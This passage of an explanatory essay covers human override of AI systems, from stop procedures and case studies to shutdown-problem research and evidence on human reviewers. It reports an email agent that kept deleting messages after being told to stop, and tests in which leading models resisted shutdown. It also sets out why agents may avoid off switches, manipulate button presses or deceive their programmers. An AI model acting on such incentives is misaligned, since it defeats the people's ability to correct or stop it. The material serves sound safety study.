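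Suppose a fault lasts 15 minutes, and the system gets 156 of its 313 decisions wrong in that time. Reviewers would need 26 hours to check all 313 and would catch 94 of the errors. If the lender has saved the original applications, it can instead repair the system and run all 313 again. At the usual error rate, about 6 of the new decisions would be wrong, and staff would need to contact only the applicants whose result had changed.

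Rollback works only on things the lender controls. It can't unsend a letter, and ISO/IEC warns that some changes to a system's surroundings are irreversible. Where rollback can't work, the lender needs a compensating action, a new act that offsets the old one. For a wrongful refusal, this could be an apology, a fresh offer and perhaps a payment towards the extra interest on a loan the applicant took elsewhere. For a duplicate payment, it would be a request for the money back, which the recipient may ignore.

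AI agents make this harder because they combine many kinds of action. An agent might update a customer's record, pay out a loan and then email the customer. Database engineers handle such sequences by pairing each step with a compensating step before the work begins. If something goes wrong, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, emailing a correction, recalling the payment and restoring the record. Any step that can't be compensated should wait for human approval or come last, after the steps that might fail have succeeded. Compensation can also fail, so a person needs to see which steps still need compensating.

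Zhu and Cai reviewed research on agents published up to August 2026. They found that the evidence that agents can act in more ways is stronger than the evidence that they can recover safely from mistakes. Some recovery tests take place only in environments that researchers can reset, so they show little about recovery in a live bank account, where transferred money may already belong to someone else. Among other safeguards, Zhu and Cai propose expanding an agent's powers only where there is evidence for safe recovery. By that standard, an agent that edits code under version control, where people can inspect and undo each change, is a better candidate for independence than one that uses a banking website.

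### Copies, sub-agents and queued work

An override has to reach everything the system has set in motion. If the lender runs its model on eight servers, stopping one leaves seven running. An agent may have started sub-agents, other agents that do parts of its task, and these can continue after it stops. Letters may be waiting at a printing firm, and payments for the overnight run.

The lender therefore needs an up-to-date list of running copies, sub-agents and queues. It can also tie each sub-agent's credentials to those of the agent that started it, so that revoking the starting agent's credentials also disables those of its sub-agents. To guard against copies missing from the list, it can use credentials that expire after ten minutes unless a central service renews them. But if that service failed, systems that were working properly would also stop.

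### The time condition

An override prevents a harm only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < time until the harm occurs.

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until somebody notices it. Decision time runs from then until someone gives the command, and execution time runs from the command until the last part of the system has stopped.

The lender's system makes about 21 decisions a minute, so a slow stop lets many more through.

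| Time taken to stop | Further decisions | Wrong at the usual 2% | Wrong if a fault affects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 21 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 313 | 6 | 156 |
| 1 hour | 1,250 | 25 | 625 |
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 |

Faster detection can prevent far more wrong decisions than a faster stop button. Suppose half of all decisions are wrong from the start of the day, and the lender's auditors check their 500 decisions in the evening. They find about 250 errors, but the system has already made 5,000 wrong decisions. If they spread the same audit over the day, they find about 31 errors in the first hour, compared with one or two normally. Even if stopping the system then takes 15 minutes, the lender avoids more than 4,000 wrong decisions. Cutting that time to one minute avoids another 146.

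The lender can also delay the harm. If it pays out loans the next morning, stopping the system in the evening still prevents losses from wrongly granted loans, though it is too late to stop the refusal letters.

Some systems do harm before anyone can stop them. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), a summary of a press report, describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A user who stopped it after 20 seconds would still have lost about 9,000 files. At that speed, people have to set an automatic limit beforehand, such as a maximum number of deletions per minute, and keep backups. The EDPS recommends guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it can't handle, and warns against assuming that the system will hand over control to a person when they arise.

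### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, its software for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened. SMARS was conventional software, but stopping it posed the same problems as stopping an AI system.

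A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server kept sending orders without accounting for the shares Knight had already traded. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion worth of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion worth of other shares. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

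Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display that limit or raise automatic alarms, and it couldn't block orders.

Knight therefore had nothing outside the failing software to enforce the account's limit. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of its business.

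Knight also lacked a procedure for emergencies. Staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they rolled back the seven servers where the new code was working to a version that contained the fault, which activated the old function there as well. They needed to cut the connection to the market, so in ISO/IEC's terms they used the wrong span of control. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

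### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It originally relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed everyone on board.

The pilots had the authority and the switches to turn the system off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing's safety assessments assumed that they would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action. Boeing had allowed them almost no time to detect the problem and decide what to do.

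The NTSB found that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said they had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time." The NTSB left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the accident investigators, so it was criticizing Boeing's assumptions, not the crews. The EDPS also blames inadequate training and limited transparency about what MCAS was doing.

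The Ethiopian crew did switch the system off. According to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*, the pilots then couldn't trim the aircraft by hand because it was flying too fast, and they switched the system back on. The off switch worked, but the pilots had no usable fallback at that speed.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS made safety depend less on a quick response from the pilots by limiting what the system could do before anyone overrode it. According to Shepardson (2019), a senior American aviation official told Congress that MCAS would not operate if its two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more. Otherwise, it could operate only once, unless the problem had gone away completely.

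### The email agent that kept going

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes how it started removing emails anyway and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed its processes. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

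Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. As Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the limit is near, the agent's software compresses the earlier text and loses some of it. Yue had given her rule in the chat, and compaction removed it.

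Yue's setup lacked two requirements for override. OpenClaw had permission to remove emails, and the only safeguard was an instruction. If Yue had given it read-only access, it couldn't have removed any emails even after losing the instruction. She also couldn't stop it from her phone without going through the model. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model understanding or obeying a command.

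According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, OpenClaw did have a separate way to stop the agent, but it required exact wording that even an AI safety researcher didn't know. A clearly labelled button would have been better.

When Yue later asked about her rule, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This conflicts with her explanation that compaction had removed the rule, but the reply is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of what caused its actions. The agent also saved the rule in a file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still an instruction that the model may fail to follow.

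### Logs and drills

The lender's log should record every override as well as the system's decisions, including who gave the override command and when. The lender should keep the log where the agent can't edit it. These records help establish who was responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end in response to the OpenClaw case. She complained that technology companies too often escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

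The figure of 15 minutes is a guess until the lender has tried its stop procedure. In a drill, a manager could feed the system a batch of invented applications with false incomes, without warning the overseers. Observers would record the times of the alarm, the stop command and the last letter, then check that the queues held and the fallback took over. If the last letter left 40 minutes after the alarm, the lender would have to plan for 833 further decisions instead of 313.

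Drills should resemble real emergencies. A stop that works on a small test system may fail at full volume, as Yue's approval rule did. The NTSB recommended that Boeing account for all the alerts pilots might face at once. The lender should therefore hold drills at busy times, with several alarms sounding, and with the usual staff rather than the engineers who built the stop.

Drills also need safeguards. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, as its order router, SMARS, did ten months later.

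## Whether a system that learns or plans will accept being stopped

A stop that the lender enforces outside the model protects people only if the system can't work around it. The lender's decision system can't, because it only decides one application after another. A system that plans many steps towards a goal or learns from rewards might work around a stop, because being stopped affects how well it does.

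A planning system can have a reason to stay switched on even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off, so avoiding the off switch helps it do its job. A learning system can also learn to avoid shutdown by trial and error. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test environments for learning agents, explains that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown when it expects a positive return from continuing and by seeking shutdown when it expects a negative one.

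In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and would make them less useful, because much of their value comes from tools such as web browsing and messaging. He and others have therefore looked for designs that give a system no incentive to resist.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in before it earns anything. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns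 to stay inside and neglects the more important job.

If someone simply brings the robot inside, the rescue looks like a consequence of going outside, and any accurate learner will take it into account. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action. The learner then treats coming inside as the robot's choice, and some learning methods can leave such forced choices out of their estimates.

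"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. More exactly, for any rule for when to interrupt and any behaviour that the interruption imposes, there must be a schedule on which the learner's chance of obeying an interruption rises to 1, while its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

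Q-learning, a standard learning method, meets this definition, but a close relative called Sarsa does not. Both estimate the value Q of taking an action a in a situation s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which adds the reward r to the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

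Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

Suppose going outside earns nothing in itself and γ is 1. Once outside, the robot can carry a box and earn 1, but half the time an interruption forces it to come in, and it earns 0.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going outside | 1, from the best next action | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Value of sorting indoors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
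| What the robot learns to do | Go outside | Stay inside |

Sarsa needs only a small change. The update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted, instead of the action the robot took. The value of going outside then rises to 1 as the robot learns.

Both methods still have to try every action repeatedly. If someone interrupted the robot every time it went outside, it would never find out what carrying a box earns. The robot must therefore sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, which is a drawback in a safety device. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of ignoring the button in a given situation can be as high as 1/√n after n visits to that situation, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A smaller chance is allowed but slows exploration.

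The proof for Q-learning covers environments with a finite number of situations, and it concerns eventual behaviour, not how long the bias lasts. Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, which counts against the claim that a very capable agent must resist interruption. But they leave open whether the result extends to methods that search for a good policy directly. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, one such method, policy gradient, is not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. Developers often train language models with such methods, so the result for Q-learning doesn't carry over to those models.

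A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also won't prepare for an interruption. If its owner stops it at two o'clock every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that getting a robot to prepare for scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when a planning system would do better by leaving its off switch working. In their game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to them.

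Suppose an agent at the lender could merge customer records that look like duplicates. The merge is worth +10 to the lender with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

A perfect human would allow the good merge and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Any gain from deferring to a human comes from what the human knows, which the agent can use only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

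If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

8 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 8 − 12p.

This is more than 4 only while p is below 1/3. Above that, the agent does better by bypassing the human.

Wrongful stops matter more here than missed mistakes, because only wrongful stops can make deferring worse than acting. Deferring to a human who approves everything is worth 4, the same as acting. The lender's reviewer misses 40% of bad decisions and wrongly stops 1% of good ones. Deferring to this reviewer is worth 0.8 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20, or about 6.3, so the agent still defers.

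The agent's confidence also matters. The table keeps the same two payoffs and changes only the probability that the merge is good.

| Probability that the merge is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a human, and any chance that the human will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the off switch. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

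*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates what the human wants. In that model, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly and produce less value. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew when the agent had more actions to choose from.

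### When the agent's model is wrong

The agent in the game acts on its own estimates, so it is least likely to defer when it is overconfident, which is when the lender most needs it to. Suppose it puts the chance of a good merge at 99% when the true figure is 80%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it bypasses the human. In reality, acting is worth 4 and deferring would have been worth 7.4.

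Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, raise a deeper objection. If programmers told an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left it uncertain about what produces that, the agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how to reach the stated goal, but its design does not allow for the possibility that the programmers stated the wrong goal.

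Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from what the human does with the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. They recommend that designers represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, and suggest looking for agents that behave well across a range of assumptions about how people decide.

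Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, offers a more general defence. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that gives some weight to human preferences should change its estimates in response. He argues that an agent could fall well short of always doing what people want and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe. This is a good reply to the worry about moderate overconfidence, but it doesn't help with the drugging agent, whose goal gives no weight to people's objections.

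### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They list four minimum conditions. The agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault;
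4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it changes itself or creates other agents.

"Corrigibility" argues that penalizing deception would not be enough, because the agent would still have a reason to search for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover. The paper instead aims to remove the incentive to deceive, and it studies a shutdown button as a simple test case.

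A shutdown button can give an agent an incentive to prevent its use or to cause it. If the agent assigns a value of 10 to carrying on and 2 to shutting down, it does better by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down were worth 15, the agent would do better by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference makes the two outcomes equally valuable. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives the value of shutting down plus a correction

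f = E(value of carrying on, if nobody presses) − E(value of shutting down, if somebody does),

where E stands for the value the agent expects. In the first case, f is 10 − 2 = 8. The agent expects 10 either way, so it won't pay anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down, because f stays the same whatever it does next.

Soares and colleagues show that this leads to two new problems. One is that the agent has no reason to keep the stop button working. Suppose it writes software for the machines on a building site. If making the machines obey the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, however much damage the machines might do after a stop, because the correction compensates the agent for that damage in advance.

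The other problem is that the agent has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Its expected value depends only on cases in which the button isn't pressed. With the arm, these are all heads, so building it is worth 10. In effect, the agent treats a commitment to shut down after bad luck as a way of preventing the bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to behaving destructively if it suffered a setback, so that people would press it.

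The second problem may be fixable with a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases. The first is harder to fix because it follows from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Stuart Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this problem but gives the agent incentives to act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

Even a perfect balance between the two outcomes would not settle what shutting down means for an agent already acting in the world. If it stops controlling heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it has built could take days. Designers again face the problem of finding a safe state. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements for a shutdown button.

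### Preferences that don't depend on when shutdown comes

Theorems about resistance to shutdown usually assume that an agent has complete preferences, so that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping this assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down. A POST agent may prefer a good hour's work to a bad one, but it has no preference between one hour's work and two.

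Here, an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from exact indifference, which any small bonus to one option would turn into a preference. A POST agent keeps choosing at random even if the longer trajectory becomes somewhat better.

In practice, an agent can rarely choose its shutdown time directly, but it can affect how likely each time is. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent scores each option by adding up the value it expects at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Making an early shutdown less likely therefore doesn't in itself raise an option's score, and the effort it takes could have gone into the agent's work.

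| Option | Value if shutdown is early | Value if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Ordinary expected value | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 3 | 5 | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| Delay the shutdown first | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 | 7 |

An ordinary agent delays the shutdown, while a Neutrality+ agent keeps working. The rule excludes delaying only because delaying has a downside. If it had none, the two sums would be equal and the rule would not exclude it.

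Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe how to train agents towards POST. An agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins on a grid. It can press a button that delays shutdown, and it can't remember its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length. The agent is playing its i-th game, k lengths are available, and it has already chosen this length a times. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has played four long games gets 0.81 times the basic reward if its fifth game is long and about 1.23 times if it is short. Because the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

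Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on simple agents in a single grid (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025). Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. These agents collected about 75% of the coin value available for the length they chose, 11% or 18% more than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means choosing each of two lengths equally often. A language model that chose between written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for randomness.

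*Towards shutdownable agents*, an online summary of the project, reports a harder test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is encouraging because the test differed from the training, but an agent that fully followed Neutrality+ wouldn't pay at all. The choices were also small and artificial, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave while working on real tasks for days.

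Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful. In one grid, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or one worth 4 in a long game. A perfectly trained agent averages 3, while one that always delayed shutdown would get 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same game length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but reply that an agent maximising them would prefer longer games and so might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that Neutrality+ agents can still be useful in the everyday sense.

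### How much resistance to expect

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely systems are to resist being stopped. Thornley has a theorem on this too, which Thorstad sets out and disputes. Under the theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, provided the agent meets six assumptions about its preferences and planning. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

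Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects human preferences could likewise prefer to keep working and still stop when asked. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train agents to dislike interfering with a button. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise ignore people's requests even when a catastrophe is at stake. The two disagree mainly about how much respect for human wishes ordinary training produces, which the theorem can't settle.

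According to another group of theorems, most possible goals, or most goals consistent with an agent's training, give the agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what holds for most variants of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. Thorstad adds that some of these theorems assume training does not constrain behaviour in new situations, whereas current models often apply what they have learned to new ones.

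Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether thirteen leading models would resist shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable did so in 88% to 95% of runs. After an explicit instruction to comply, they resisted in 0%, 2% and 72% of runs. The researchers conclude that resistance can be difficult to eliminate in some systems, but a team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated it in three leading models. Thorstad considers the original results weak evidence about catastrophic cases, because they come from one task with no serious harm at stake and resistance after the instruction was largely confined to Grok 4.

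## Whether human overrides make decisions better

Even if a system accepts every override, its decisions get better only if people correct more of them than they spoil. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that people correct, and f the share of its right decisions that they wrongly reverse. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding helps when

d × e > f × (1 − e).

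At the lender, reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they examine (d) and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones (f). If they examine all 10,000 decisions, they correct 120 and wrongly change 98, a net gain of 22 correct decisions. If they examine only the 670 that the alarm flags, they correct 108 and wrongly change about 5, a net gain of about 103.

Full review leaves very little room for mistaken reversals. At a 2% error rate, its gain vanishes once reviewers reverse about 1.2% of right decisions (f), so going from 10 such reversals per thousand right decisions to 12 is enough to eliminate the gain. Reviewers of flagged cases could reverse 22% of the right decisions they see before doing more harm than good, because more than a quarter of the decisions they review are wrong.

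When a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, overrides make decisions better overall if more than half of them are right. In the lender's case, 55% are right under full review and 96% under selective review. The lender can estimate this share by having auditors re-examine a sample of overrides, which costs much less than re-examining everything.

A wrongful reversal may do more or less harm than one of the system's own errors. If it did one and a half times as much, the 98 wrongful reversals would do more harm than the 120 corrections prevented, and full review would make things worse. Wrongful reversals can also do harm later if the lender trains the system on them.

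### What happens as the system improves

The next table keeps the reviewers and the alarm as they are and changes only the system's error rate.

| Error rate | Net gain from full review | Net gain from reviewing flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 510 | 536 |
| 5% | 205 | 265 |
| 2% | 22 | 103 |
| 1% | −39 | 49 |
| 0.5% | −70 | 22 |

When the AI's error rate is below about 1.6%, full review does more harm than good, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before. They have fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn. Selective review keeps helping until the error rate drops to about 0.1%.

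In practice the reviewers would probably do worse than this, because developers tend to remove the errors that are easiest to recognise. Reviewers may also find the remaining errors hard to spot, in which case d would fall along with e.

Laux reports that the European Parliament proposed a similar condition for Article 14 in 2023, under which people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or harm its performance. The adopted article contains no such limit.

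### Overrides in courts and child protection

In real decisions, d and f are hard to measure. Bail judges in the United States decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial, and many of them see an algorithm's recommendation first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

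A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, so her overrides alone don't show how skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

That comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released a larger share of comparable defendants.

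At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that included facts the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges, where the defendant lived and any signs of mental illness. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm. The estimates assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required, though the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

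People did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016 and later found that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores and examining 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

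Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the others. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, the two rates would have been about the same. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

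The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool marked cases with these top scores for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked because of the fault.

The hotline study by De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers against a faulty score, while the bail study compared judges against an algorithm that worked as designed. A person with the case file can see that a score leaves out a family's history, but has no such clue when a working model's prediction happens to be wrong. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that people can catch malfunctions, but much weaker evidence that they can predict better than a working model.

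Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour using a risk score. The workers predicted less accurately than the score alone, and seeing it led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The workers were not judges and their answers did not affect real defendants, but Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

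Allegheny County showed no such pattern. After it introduced the score, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. An organisation therefore has to check its own records for unequal overriding.

### When two opinions are worse than one

A reviewer and a system that know different things should decide better together than either does alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and 324 patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five specialists.

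The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve it, reducing their average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

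Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two estimates were independent, the combined chance would be about 84%. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and the combined chance should stay at 70%.

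A statistical model that correctly combined the radiologists' assessments with the AI's predictions was more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until people learn to combine the two properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

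Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these experiments come close to review with the power to override.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds.

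| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, oversight of very accurate systems would suffer, because people would be worst at choosing when to override the systems that outperform them.

Studies of newer models show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, so individual figures may contain errors. Because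 peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's.

Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the later one people gained more from AI that explained its output. Both analyses offer weak evidence that dividing a task between a person and a machine works better than having each make the whole decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the task this way, and the later finding is a correlation.

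Selective review can still improve decisions. At the lender, it raises the share of flagged decisions that are right from 73% to 89%, a gain that would be hard to see in an average over all cases.

### What separates good overriders from poor ones

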